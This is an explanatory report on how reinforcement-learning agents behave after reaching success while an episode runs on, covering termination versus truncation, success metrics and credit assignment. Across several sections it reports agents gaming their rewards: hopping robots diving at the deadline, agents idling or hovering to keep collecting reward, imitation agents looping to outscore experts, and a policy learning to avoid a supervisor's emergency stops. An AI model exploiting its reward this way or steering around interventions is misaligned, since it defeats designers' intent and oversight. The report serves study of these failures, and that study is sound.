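# How agents behave after they succeed while the episode continues

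## Episodes, success signals and what can follow success

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Designers usually give it a task with a goal, and train and score it on a signal that shows when it has reached that goal. The agent can often keep acting after that. Its later actions may preserve the result, spoil it or waste effort on it, and the signal may not reflect any of this.

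Suppose a robot arm has to stand a cup on a saucer. After 40 control steps the cup is upright and the gripper has let go, so the simulator registers success. The controller keeps running, and as the arm moves back toward its resting pose, its wrist clips the handle. By step 100 the cup is lying on its side. One common scoring rule counts this run as solved, while another counts it as a failure. Whether training gave the controller any incentive to avoid the cup after placing it depends on how the training runs ended.

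### Policies, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (joint angles, camera images, the text on a terminal) and acts. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action the environment hands back a reward, which is a single number, and the rewards of a run add up to its return. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

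R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps following its policy. It does not include rewards the agent has already collected.

An episode is one run, from a starting state to an end. The success condition is the test on the state of the world that counts the task as achieved: for the cup, perhaps that it stands upright on the saucer with the gripper open. Episodes can end in two ways. Termination ends an episode because of what happened in it, and Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the manual for a widely used interface between agents and environments, gives task success, task failure and a robot falling down as examples. Truncation ends an episode because a time or step limit ran out. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* gives the practical reason for such limits, which is to keep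 an agent from wandering in circles forever, and places them outside the environment proper. (A limit that belongs to the task itself, like the clock in a timed game, counts as termination.)

Earlier versions of the interface used one "done" flag for both termination and truncation. The difference matters for learning because no reward counts after termination, whereas the agent could have received more reward if a truncated episode had continued.

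This report studies post-success steps, which are the steps an agent takes after the success condition first holds and before the episode ends. These steps exist only if the episode continues after success. In the older Gym library, once an episode reached a terminal state, calling the step function again could return undefined results.

### Reaching the goal, being there at the end, and staying

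A designer who asks for "the cup on the saucer" might want the cup to be there at some point during the run, to be there when the run ends, or to stay there after the robot puts it down. People don't distinguish these in everyday language because they seldom knock a cup they have just set down.

Linear temporal logic, a notation for properties of sequences of states, distinguishes reaching a goal from staying there. The operator F means "at some time from now on" and G means "at every time from now on". If g means "the success condition holds now", then F g requires the agent to reach the goal at some time, and F G g requires the goal to hold at every time from some point onward. Voloshin, Verma and Yue, in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, call the first reachability and the second stability. Their running example is a dot that moves around a plane with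 coloured zones. A dot that crosses the yellow zone and leaves has satisfied F y, where y means "in the yellow zone". F G y requires the dot to eventually enter the zone and stay there.

They track the second demand, F G y, with a three-state machine. The dot begins in a waiting state, where it can move in and out of the yellow zone without penalty. It chooses when to jump to a committed state, after which a single step outside yellow sends it to a permanent failed state. F G y therefore allows any number of early visits to yellow that end, as long as one visit lasts forever.

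Formulas such as F G g, which says that g eventually holds for good, describe infinite sequences. Voloshin and colleagues point out that a finite stretch of behaviour can give evidence that an agent satisfies such a formula but cannot in general prove it. Real episodes are finite, and De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that on a finite sequence F G g is equivalent to g holding at the last step. If g holds from some step through to the end, it holds at the last step. Conversely, if g holds at the last step, then it holds from that step to the end, which satisfies F G g.

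A score that checks the final state is therefore an exact test of F G g for a finite run. It is a rather weak test of what the designer probably meant, because a run passes even if the cup first comes upright on the last of 100 steps. A stricter requirement that still makes sense on finite runs is F g ∧ G(g → G g), which says that the agent reaches the goal and the goal holds from then on. A robot that rights the cup, knocks it over and rights it again by the end of the episode fails this requirement but passes the final-state test.

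Some designers count a task as a success only if the result lasts. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026), a robot that turns a mug right side up succeeds fully only if the mug remains upright after release, and one that pulls a mug into a marked square succeeds only if the mug is still inside after all motion stops. Without such a condition, success can be registered before the outcome is settled. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) describes a simulated task of storing a block in a drawer and leaving the drawer open. Without an extra verification step, the success test was met while the block was still falling at about 1.66 metres per second, or roughly 8 centimetres per control step at 20 steps per second. The block may well have landed properly, but the test did not check whether it had.

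### Two scores for the same run

ManiSkill, a simulator with a large set of robot manipulation tasks, has a standard protocol that makes the difference measurable. Under its *Setup* guidelines, a fair evaluation sets the option ignore_terminations to true, which switches off the reset that normally follows success or failure. Every run then lasts until the step limit. The software records several measures, including success once, which counts an episode as solved if the success condition held at any step, and success at end, which requires the condition to hold at the final step.

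ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium* records success once with a flag that turns on at the first success and stays on until the next episode. It records success at end by copying the current step's result, but only when terminations are off. If an episode stops at its first success, every solved run also ends in success, so the two measures are the same. Terminations are on by default, so an agent trained under the default and evaluated under the protocol first encounters post-success steps during evaluation.

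Suppose the cup robot makes ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Runs | First success | What happens next | Success once | Success at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | step 40 | the cup stays put | yes | yes |
| 5 | step 35 | the arm knocks the cup over at step 50 and rights it at step 75 | yes | yes |
| 6–7 | step 45 | the arm knocks the cup over at step 60 | yes | no |
| 8 | step 30 | the cup creeps sideways and tips off at step 90 | yes | no |
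| 9–10 | never | the arm never places the cup | no | no |

Success once is 80% and success at end is 50%, because in three of the ten runs the robot lost a successful result and did not recover it. Run 5 counts as a success on both measures even though the cup spent 25 steps on its side, and only four runs meet the stricter formula above. Success at end also depends on the step limit. With a limit of 80 steps, run 8 would end while the cup was still on the saucer, and the score would rise to 60% with no change in the robot's behaviour.

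The gap can be much wider in practice. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) trained a simulated mobile robot on household chores and reported both scores over 1,000 episodes per task. The reinforcement-learning policy scored 84.5% on both measures for opening a kitchen drawer in apartment layouts held back from training. For opening a fridge, it scored 88.1% on success once and 37.3% on success at end. A second policy, trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, fell from 53.7% to 1.5% on the fridge task.

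Nearly all of the gap between success once and success at end on the fridge task comes from runs in which the robot opened the door, returned to rest and then exceeded a limit on cumulative collision force. Because the force only accumulates, such a run cannot regain success, wherever the door ends up. Shukla and colleagues separately labeled runs in which the robot accidentally closed the door after success, and 0% of runs received that label. The label covers only runs that stayed under the force limit, so the door could still have closed during a heavy collision. A low success at end rate therefore shows that some condition in the success test stopped being true, but not which one. Shukla and colleagues also chose which version of each policy to keep by its success once rate, so the selection did not depend on what happened after success.

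Some tasks suit neither score. *AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for controlling differently shaped robots, scores a reaching task by averaging a reward for closeness to the target over 10,000 steps, so an arm that touches the target and then wanders off scores lower the longer it stays away. For a pushing task, it measures the share of episodes in which the block gets to the correct side.

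### What can follow success

Five kinds of behaviour need explaining.

- Holding. The agent keeps the success condition true until the episode ends, whether by correcting small errors or by keeping out of the way. The instructions to the model in *ARC* (2026), a reasoning method for robot models, ask for the second: once the task is complete everything stays as it is, the open gripper withdraws gently upward, and the robot must not disturb the object it has placed.
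- Drifting. The result decays with no single action to blame, like the creeping cup in run 8. Shukla and colleagues label a placing run a "dubious success" when the object leaves the goal region after success. This happened in up to 4.9% of runs, depending on the object and policy, though the label does not separate an object that rolled away from one that the robot pushed.
- Undoing. A later action reverses the result. In one drawer task in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning*, the robot's grasp pushed the drawer closed after an earlier step had opened it, and none of the available opening policies could cope with the position in which this left the arm.
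- Over-verification. The agent goes on checking a task that it has already solved. The result may survive this, but time and computation go to waste, and each further physical action is another chance to break something. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *CaPtain*, trained a small vision-language model to control a robot by writing code, and charged it a small cost for any activity after the scene was solved.
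- Leaving clean-up undone. Some tasks have a required step that comes after the main goal. To set the table in ManiSkill-HAB, the robot opens a drawer, takes out a bowl, puts it on the table and then closes the drawer. That benchmark does score the closing. A success condition that looked only at the bowl would already hold with the drawer hanging open. Psychologists call the human version, forgetting such a last step once the main goal is reached, a post-completion error.

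One run can show several of these behaviors. An agent that keeps lifting the cup to check its position is over-verifying, and if it drops the cup, it also undoes its success.

### How episodes come to continue

In simulation, episodes usually continue after success because their length is fixed. Simulators run many copies of an environment in parallel, and under ManiSkill's protocol all of them stop together at the step limit, so a run solved at step 30 continues until then. RLinf is a framework for training robot policies, and the *ManiSkill OOD Evaluation* page of its manual gives typical settings of 80 steps with terminations ignored. RLinf's *Logs and Results* page defines the task success rate as "success once", meaning that a run counts if it succeeds at any step, so nothing that happens after success can lower the main score. Other evaluations have no steps after success. *LIBERO-RECOVER*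 (2026), a benchmark for recovery from failures, formalises standard evaluation as a run whose terminal state satisfies the goal.

A physical robot has no built-in last step, and in the laboratory a person often decides when to stop it. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025), researchers ran each policy until a human evaluator judged that it had succeeded, until it reached a dangerous or irrecoverable state, or until 100 steps had passed. To count as a success, a placed object had to be stable and out of the gripper. A robot at work may have nobody to end the run, and it may have another job to start. In the longer chores of ManiSkill-HAB, the robot moves to the next subtask as soon as the current one succeeds. Shukla and colleagues found that it completed some whole chores less often than its success rates on the separate parts would predict, and they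 suggest that part of the shortfall comes from the robot disturbing objects it had already dealt with.

A language model called once produces a reply and stops. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out the actions in the reply, appends the results and calls the model again. In the system that Fan and colleagues built, this loop runs for up to 60 calls. It ends when the model replies without a further action, normally after calling a function named finish, or when a budget of calls, physical actions or time runs out. At test time, reaching the goal does not by itself end the loop, so the model has to recognise that it is done. Fan and colleagues therefore report two scores. Success at end measures whether the goal holds in the final state, and a stricter score also requires the model to have called finish.

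## What an agent learns from how its episodes end

If a robot's training episodes end as soon as the cup is on the saucer, the robot gets no feedback on what it does to the cup afterwards. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms rate an action by the reward it brought plus an estimate of the reward still to come, and how an episode ends determines whether the algorithm includes that estimate.

### The value target

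Suppose an agent in state s takes an action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The algorithm keeps an estimate v of the value of each state. After the step, it moves its estimate for s toward a target y:

y = r, if the episode terminated at s′

y = r + γv(s′), if it did not

Researchers call this use of v(s′) to improve the estimate for s bootstrapping. Termination removes the γv(s′) term, whereas truncation should leave it in.

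Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for placing a cup on a saucer. If the episode ends at success, the target is 1 whether the cup sits squarely on the saucer or teeters on the rim. If the episode continues and the agent gets a reward for every step the cup stays up, the value of the next state, v(s′), is higher when the cup sits squarely, which raises the value of placing it that way.

When episodes end at success, the training data also contains no actions taken after the cup is in place, so the agent never learns what bumping the cup does. Its policy is usually a neural network, which outputs an action for any observation. Its actions after success therefore depend on how the network generalises from the states it saw in training, such as an arm hovering beside a cup that still needs placing. The arm may happen to keep clear of the cup, but training didn't select for that.

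Designers sometimes use episode endings to filter the training data. In *DeepMimic* (2018), where simulated characters learn physical skills from example motions, an episode ends when the character falls. Without that rule, characters struggling on the ground would dominate the early training data, and the network would use much of its capacity to model them. Ending an episode at success also filters the data, but it removes what happens after success.

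The loss of later reward and the loss of later data usually come together, but they don't have to:

| What happens at the event | Do earlier actions get credit for later reward? | Does the agent gather data on what follows? |
|---|---|---|
| Termination, then a reset | no | no |
| Truncation, then a reset | yes, through an estimate | no |
| Terminal flag, but the run goes on | no | yes |
| No flag, and the run goes on | yes | yes |

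Truncating the episode at success, rather than terminating it, puts v(s′) back into the target. But the agent still has no experience of acting from s′, so the network has to extrapolate v(s′), and changing the flag doesn't by itself teach a robot to leave the cup alone.

### Drop or place

A small example shows how much it can matter how an episode ends. A robot holds an object over a target with ten steps to go. Dropping the object succeeds immediately with probability 0.95, but after a successful drop the object rolls off half the time. Placing the object succeeds one step later, also with probability 0.95, and the object stays.

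| Scoring rule | Drop | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Success pays 1 and ends the episode, γ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9405 |
| Success pays 1 and ends the episode, no discount | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only the last step counts, no discount | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| Each of the ten steps in the success state pays 1, no discount | 5.225 | 8.55 |

When the episode ends at success, the rolling doesn't affect the calculation. Without a discount, the two actions have equal value, and training gives the robot no reason to prefer either. With a discount, the extra step multiplies the value of placing by 0.99, so dropping has the higher value. Placing would need a success rate of about 96% to match it. Designers add discounts partly to make agents act promptly, which here favours dropping, the sloppier method.

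If only the last step counts, dropping is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, because the object has to be there at the end. Under the per-step rule, a successful drop earns a reward of 1 when the object lands and 9 more if it stays, so dropping is worth 0.95 × (1 + 0.5 × 9) = 5.225. Placing misses the first reward but earns the other 9, so it is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

The per-step result depends on how much time is left. With n steps remaining, dropping is worth 0.475(n + 1) and placing is worth 0.95(n − 1). The two are equal at n = 3, and with two steps left dropping is worth 1.425 and placing 0.95. So a rule that rewards the robot for keeping the object in place still favours a careless drop near the end of the episode, at least if the robot can tell that the end is near and that nothing after it counts.

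### Why ending on failure teaches care

Ending an episode when the agent fails can discourage failure, because the agent loses the reward it would have earned later. Suppose a walking robot can expect 50 more points if it stays upright, and a hasty stride has a 10% chance of causing a fall that ends the episode. The stride then lowers the robot's expected reward by about 5 points, although the designer wrote no penalty for falling. In general, an action with probability p of a terminating error lowers expected reward by about pγV, where V is the value of the state the agent would otherwise have reached.

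By the same formula, an agent that has collected all the reward it can get has no reason to avoid a fall, because V is 0 and the expected loss is therefore 0 for any p. If only small penalties remain, such as those for energy use, V is negative and a fall that ends the episode increases the agent's return. This applies to a robot whose episode continues after it has received its one reward for placing a cup.

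Legged robots provide good evidence that ending an episode on failure works while the agent still has reward to lose. In *Constrained Skill Discovery* (2024), a simulated four-legged ANYmal robot learned from intrinsic rewards alone, with none for specific tasks. Without termination conditions, it fell down and rolled around. Ending the episode whenever its body touched the ground was enough to make it walk well. Some of the improvement may come from the change in training data, since this robot has great trouble getting up and would otherwise spend much of its training on the floor.

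Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, came closer to isolating the effect on value. They trained the same algorithms on two versions of several walking and running tasks. In both versions, when the robot was about to fall, the simulator put it back on its feet and subtracted 10 points from its reward. The agent's return stopped at that reset in the episodic version but included later rewards in the continuing version. With soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, the episodic humanoid needed 1.4 resets per 10,000 steps and the continuing one needed 163.5. The continuing humanoid had learned to move aggressively and accept the penalties, and even with them included it received more reward per step, 8.01 against 6.16.

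Termination therefore acts like a large penalty whose size the designer doesn't set directly. When Wan and colleagues raised the reset penalty in the continuing version to 100, the humanoid's resets fell to 2.2 per 10,000 steps, and its reward rate, excluding penalties, hardly changed. The two versions don't always differ in resets. A four-legged "ant" trained with an older algorithm, DDPG, needed about the same number in both, 21.3 and 23.5.

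### Lost lives in Atari games

In many Atari games the player has several lives, and researchers have long disagreed about whether losing one should end the episode. DQN, the network that first learned dozens of these games from the screen image, treated every lost life as the end of an episode during training. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) rebuilt DQN in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* and compared training with and without that rule. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, scores rose much faster with the rule. Without it, the agent reached a similar level about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more. In Seaquest, a more complicated game, the agent trained with the rule stayed well ahead throughout.

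Almost all Atari rewards are positive, so a terminal flag on a lost life gives the learning algorithm a lot of information by marking the end of all reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death achieved a high score in Breakout without using the game's own points. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) hid lost lives and episode ends from its Atari agents because these signals revealed part of the task, which the agents were meant to learn from human judgements.

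The flag is also wrong, because the game goes on after a lost life. A target that stops at r gives the rest of the game a value of 0, so the agent can't learn what a life is worth. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) describes the result as risk aversion, and its agents trained instead on episodes that lasted until the game was over. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found in *Dopamine* that the lost-life rule improves performance in some simpler games, and they cite earlier work in which it hurt performance in others. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends ending episodes only when the game ends, but acknowledges that agents then often struggle to learn the significance of losing a life.

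Some Atari researchers send the terminal flag without resetting the game, so the agent still sees what comes later. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compares results on three games with and without this flag and concludes that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

### Partial terminations

A method called Constraints as Terminations turns the failure ending into something a designer can adjust. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, give every violation of a limit, such as too much torque in a joint, a termination probability δ between 0 and 1. The agent then maximises the expected value of

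Σₜ [ γ(1 − δ₀) × γ(1 − δ₁) × … × γ(1 − δₜ) ] rₜ

so a violation at one step scales down the reward from that step and from all later ones. The probability grows with the size of the violation:

δ = maxᵢ pᵢ × clip(cᵢ / cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 0, 1)

Here cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and pᵢ is a ceiling that the designer chooses. The simulator doesn't reset the robot after a violation, which lets it learn to recover. If δ is 0.25 and the robot would otherwise earn 80 more points, the violation reduces that by 20. If it would earn nothing more, it loses nothing, as with an ordinary failure ending. The method also assumes that rewards are never negative, since cutting off negative rewards would benefit the robot.

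Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. They set the ceiling at 1 for collisions and hard foot impacts, and for the other constraints they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a method based on penalties, and earned more reward. When any violation cut off all future reward, the robot learned nothing and its reward was 0. An untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it probably never received a usable signal.

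Such caution can stop an agent from acting. On real stairs, the Solo-12 policy that earned reward for matching a commanded speed often did not climb sideways, and it succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. A version that treated the commanded speed as a constraint succeeded in 85% but exceeded the torque limit more often. Similarly, in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a policy trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tends to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling.

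Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, showed that the terminal flag can produce such avoidance without a penalty. They studied agents that learn from an emergency stop, which a supervisor triggers when something looks wrong. In one test, they fine-tuned an existing policy for Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and set the added reward for a stop to zero. This should have left the policy unchanged, but each stop counted as termination, so it cut off every other term in the training objective. The policy shifted to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

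The remedy was to treat a stop as truncation. With e = 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, this changes the target at a stop from −e to −e + γV(s′), so a stop carries only the penalty the designer set. This doesn't fix an objective that rewards only avoiding interventions. When the supervisor intervened only against fast descents near the ground, an earlier method that just minimises interventions produced landers that stayed away from the ground.

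### Time limits and the diving hopper

The best demonstration of agents becoming careless comes from research on time limits. In 2018 the standard control tasks in OpenAI's Gym stopped after a preset number of steps, and learning programs commonly treated the timeout like a fall. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that this confuses two kinds of task. In one, the designer wants the best performance within a fixed period. In the other, the task has no natural end, and the limit is there only to restart the agent from varied situations.

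They argued that an agent needs to know how much time is left when a task has a real deadline. Otherwise the same state gets a target of r when time runs out and r + γv(s′) when it doesn't, and the value estimate settles on an average that is wrong in both cases. If the agent's observation includes the remaining time, it can learn a separate value of the state for each amount of time left.

The Last Moment problem is a simple case. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. With a limit of T steps, the best policy is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last, so every episode ends in B. Without discounting, jumping one step earlier gives a total of 1 − 1 = 0, and jumping any earlier gives a negative total. An agent that can't tell how much time is left does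 best by never jumping.

In another of their problems, risk-taking changes as time runs out. A car waits in a queue, nine slots from an exit that gives a reward of 1. The safe action moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit and the other 10% of overtaking attempts leave it where it was. With one step left, it should overtake, because its chance of reaching the exit is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. With two steps left, it should try the safe action first, which gives a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 for overtaking first. Overtaking is equally likely to cause a crash in both cases, but with two steps left a crash also takes away the car's second attempt.

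Pardo and colleagues then found the same pattern in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying up. They trained it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in episodes of 300 steps. The agent that was given the remaining time learned to hop efficiently and then, just before the limit, to throw itself forward and fall, which they call a "photo finish". Falling earlier would have forfeited a lot of future reward, but in the last few steps almost none was left to lose, and the dive gained some distance.

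The dive is optimal under the stated objective. It is a fault only if the hopper is supposed to keep going, since it would hit the ground as soon as the simulation continued. The agent without a clock didn't learn to dive. Leaving out the clock doesn't guarantee that an agent won't learn to, though, because other observations can correlate with time. Pardo and colleagues give the distance travelled as an example.

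For tasks without a natural end, they proposed partial-episode bootstrapping, which means keeping the γv(s′) term whenever a time limit stops the run. In terms of a whole episode, the value of a state becomes

v(s) = E[ reward collected up to the limit T + γᵀ⁻ᵗ v(S_T) ]

where t is the current step and S_T is the state at the limit. A hopper about to crash has a low v(S_T), so the dive no longer pays. Trained in episodes of only 200 steps, an agent using this method went on to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. In a separate comparison with 300-step training episodes and tests of up to a million steps, it clearly outperformed ordinary PPO on both Hopper and a two-legged walker.

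The method also changed which goals an agent pursued. In a small grid, one goal was worth 50 points and another 20, each move subtracted 1 point, and every training run ended after three steps. An agent that could see how much time was left went to the nearer goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stayed put. The bootstrapping agent learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere, although many routes there took more than three steps. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a target, which moved to a new place each time the cube reached it. Training runs lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than one trained with ordinary PPO.

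These results depend on conditions that ending an episode at success removes, so they don't offer a general cure for agents that neglect what happens later. Hopping is cyclic, so the states a hopper passes through at step 5,000 resemble those at step 50, and short episodes contain data on all of them. The cube task restarts from wherever the last push left the ball. But a cup standing on its saucer is a new kind of state, and an agent whose episodes end there has never acted in one. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and therefore enough exploration or sufficiently varied starting states. They also leave genuine terminations alone, so if success is terminal in the environment, the target is still r. Gymnasium later separated termination from truncation, which lets a program apply their rule correctly, but someone still has to decide whether success counts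 as termination or truncation.

### When finishing costs reward

An agent that earns something at every step has a reason not to finish a task whose completion ends the episode. Suppose finishing pays F, and an unfinished step pays c. Waiting one step and then finishing is worth c + γF, which beats finishing now whenever

c > (1 − γ)F

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a completion bonus of 100, an agent earns a higher return by waiting one step before finishing than by finishing now if the step reward is above 1. If the situation looks the same at the next step, waiting is again the better choice, and the agent never finishes.

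Designers often create this problem by accident when they add small rewards to guide learning. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) earns a bonus for reaching a place from which it can see its target, and a smaller reward for facing the target. It exploits the smaller reward by standing still while facing the target. In the experiments of Pardo and colleagues, a hopper with no clock and no discount learned to stay actively in place and collect its bonus for not falling. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a simulated walker did best with a survival bonus of 1 per step. Without a bonus, the walker had too much difficulty discovering a basic gait. When the bonus is too large, the algorithm exploits it and neglects the other parts of the reward.

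Safety rules near the goal make delay even more attractive. *SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) applied Constraints as Terminations to spacecraft docking, where the speed limit drops to 0.05 metres per second within half a metre of the dock. The policy trained for a simulated CubeSat, a small satellite, obeyed the constraints well but entered the docking corridor in only 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task.

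They proved that hovering can be better than docking. Suppose a position just outside the dock gives a reward of R per step at no risk, and entering the dock ends the reward. Hovering forever is worth R/(1 − γ) and entering is worth 0, so hovering is better for any positive R. Even if the docked state gives a reward of r_G per step, hovering is better when R > κr_G, where κ depends on the termination probability inside the dock. κ drops from 1 when that probability is zero to 0.023 when it is 0.3, where docking is better only if its reward per step is more than forty times the reward for hovering nearby.

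To correct this, Arora and colleagues added a second value estimate that counts 1 for every step within the docking tolerances and ignores terminations caused by safety violations. The completion rate rose to 79.4%, and average compliance with the constraints dropped slightly, from 0.971 to 0.945. Completion required holding the docked position for 100 steps in a row, and the new signal rewarded the satellite for staying in that position as well as for reaching it.

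Delay can also arise without any termination, if finishing takes the agent away from a state that keeps giving it reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that waits in a common state for a long time, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of -1, reaches a goal with a reward of M, and returns to the common state. Suppose M is 100, the wait averages 100 steps, and the designer mistakenly sets the intermediate state's reward at M/20, or 5. A full round then gives the agent 105 points in about 102 steps, while staying in the intermediate state gives it 5 points every step. An agent that maximises this mistaken reward therefore stays in the intermediate state and loses 1 point per step under the true reward, the worst result possible.

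### Absorbing states

The opposite bias appears when every step gives a negative reward. The agent then gains by ending the episode as fast as it can, and failing may be the quickest way. Both biases come from an implicit assumption that everything after the end is worth exactly 0, which is less than a stream of positive rewards and more than a stream of negative ones.

This assumption causes particular trouble in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In the adversarial version, a second network called the discriminator outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher for behaviour that looks more like the expert's. The agent's reward is computed from D, commonly as −log(1 − D), which is always positive. Another option is log D, which is always negative. So the first formula favours long episodes and the second favours short ones, even before the discriminator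 has learned anything about the expert.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) works through a case in which the agent can outscore the expert by not finishing. There are two ordinary states and a goal, and the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second, and about 0 for going back from state 2 to state 1, which the expert never does. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477, or about 0.77. A route that goes back once before finishing gets the first reward twice and has a return of about 1.06. If the rewards stayed fixed, going back and forth forever would have a return of about 15.

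Their correction makes the end of the episode an explicit state. After the last real step, the agent enters an absorbing state, which leads only to itself whatever the agent does. An extra input tells the discriminator that this state is absorbing, and the discriminator learns a reward for it just as for any other. If r_A is that reward, the return from the final real step becomes

r + γr_A + γ²r_A + … = r + γr_A/(1 − γ)

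In the example above, finishing beats looping forever once r_A exceeds about 0.15. Expert demonstrations that reach the goal contain the absorbing state, so the discriminator can learn that being in that state is expert-like. If the experts avoid ending the episode, as a good walker does by not falling, the discriminator can learn that being in the absorbing state is not expert-like.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested tasks where always-positive rewards help and tasks where they hurt. On Hopper, which mostly requires the agent to stay upright, they replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's reward without any demonstrations, because it received a constant positive reward for as long as it stayed up. On two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the positive reward formula failed completely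 even with 600 demonstrations. With learned rewards for absorbing states, the agent soon imitated the human demonstrators. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that even constant rewards can outperform both usual formulas, depending on the environment. An agent can therefore get a good imitation score more because of the reward's sign than because of anything it learned from the expert.

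*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out two practical drawbacks of the correction: it requires extra software around each environment, and it turns a finite task into an infinite one. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried computing the infinite sum directly, but found this much less stable than learning the value step by step. A later method, *LS-IQ* (2023), uses the direct formula, r_A/(1 − γ), with r_A fixed at one level for expert data and another for the agent's own data.

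Treating the end of an episode as an absorbing state gives finishing the correct value, but it assumes that nothing the agent does afterwards can change the outcome. That is true of a finished game. In the case of the cup on the saucer, however, the robot is credited with success forever, even though its wrist could knock the cup off as the arm returns to rest.

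## How training credits actions taken after success

Many training programs let the simulator run on after success, so the robot does get to act with the cup already on its saucer. Whether it learns anything from those actions depends on the reward. A common choice is latched success, a rule under which success, once registered, cannot be lost by later actions. If gₜ is 1 when the success condition holds at step t and 0 when it doesn't, the reward for the whole run is

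R = max(g₀, g₁, …, g_T)

After the first 1 in that list, R is 1 whatever the robot does next.

Learning algorithms adjust a policy using the advantage of each action, which is the expected return after taking that action minus the expected return from the state beforehand. With a single reward for success, the expected return is the probability of success, so *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an action's advantage as the expected change in that probability. Suppose a robot holding a cup over a saucer has an 80% chance of succeeding. Lowering the cup steadily raises the chance to 95%, an advantage of +0.15, and jerking the wrist cuts it to 50%, an advantage of −0.30. Once success has registered, the probability is 1 before and after every action, so gently withdrawing the gripper and sweeping the cup onto the floor both have an advantage of 0.

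So the agent now gathers data on what follows success, but the reward doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones after that point. A reward that still varies after success would provide this information. For example, in CaPtain, Fan and colleagues applied a small penalty for activity in a solved scene.

### One score for every action

An algorithm has to estimate advantages from sampled runs, and one popular method gives every action in a run the same estimate. Researchers use it to train vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. The method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, came from the training of language models. It runs the policy several times on the same task and compares the total rewards:

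Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every action in run i then gets the advantage Aᵢ. This method, called outcome credit, gives every action in an episode the same credit or blame, based on the final result.

In a group of four runs with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the robot in the second run places the cup at step 40 and knocks it over at step 60, the reward is still 1 under latched success, and knocking the cup over gets the same +1 advantage as placing it.

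Scoring the final state would give this group rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and advantages of about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Training would then penalize the knock, but also the 40 steps in which the robot placed the cup correctly.

Outcome credit works the same way for language-model agents. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), the training loss multiplies a single advantage by the summed log-probability of every token the model produced. If an agent runs a needless command after fixing a bug, the command therefore gets the same credit as the fix.

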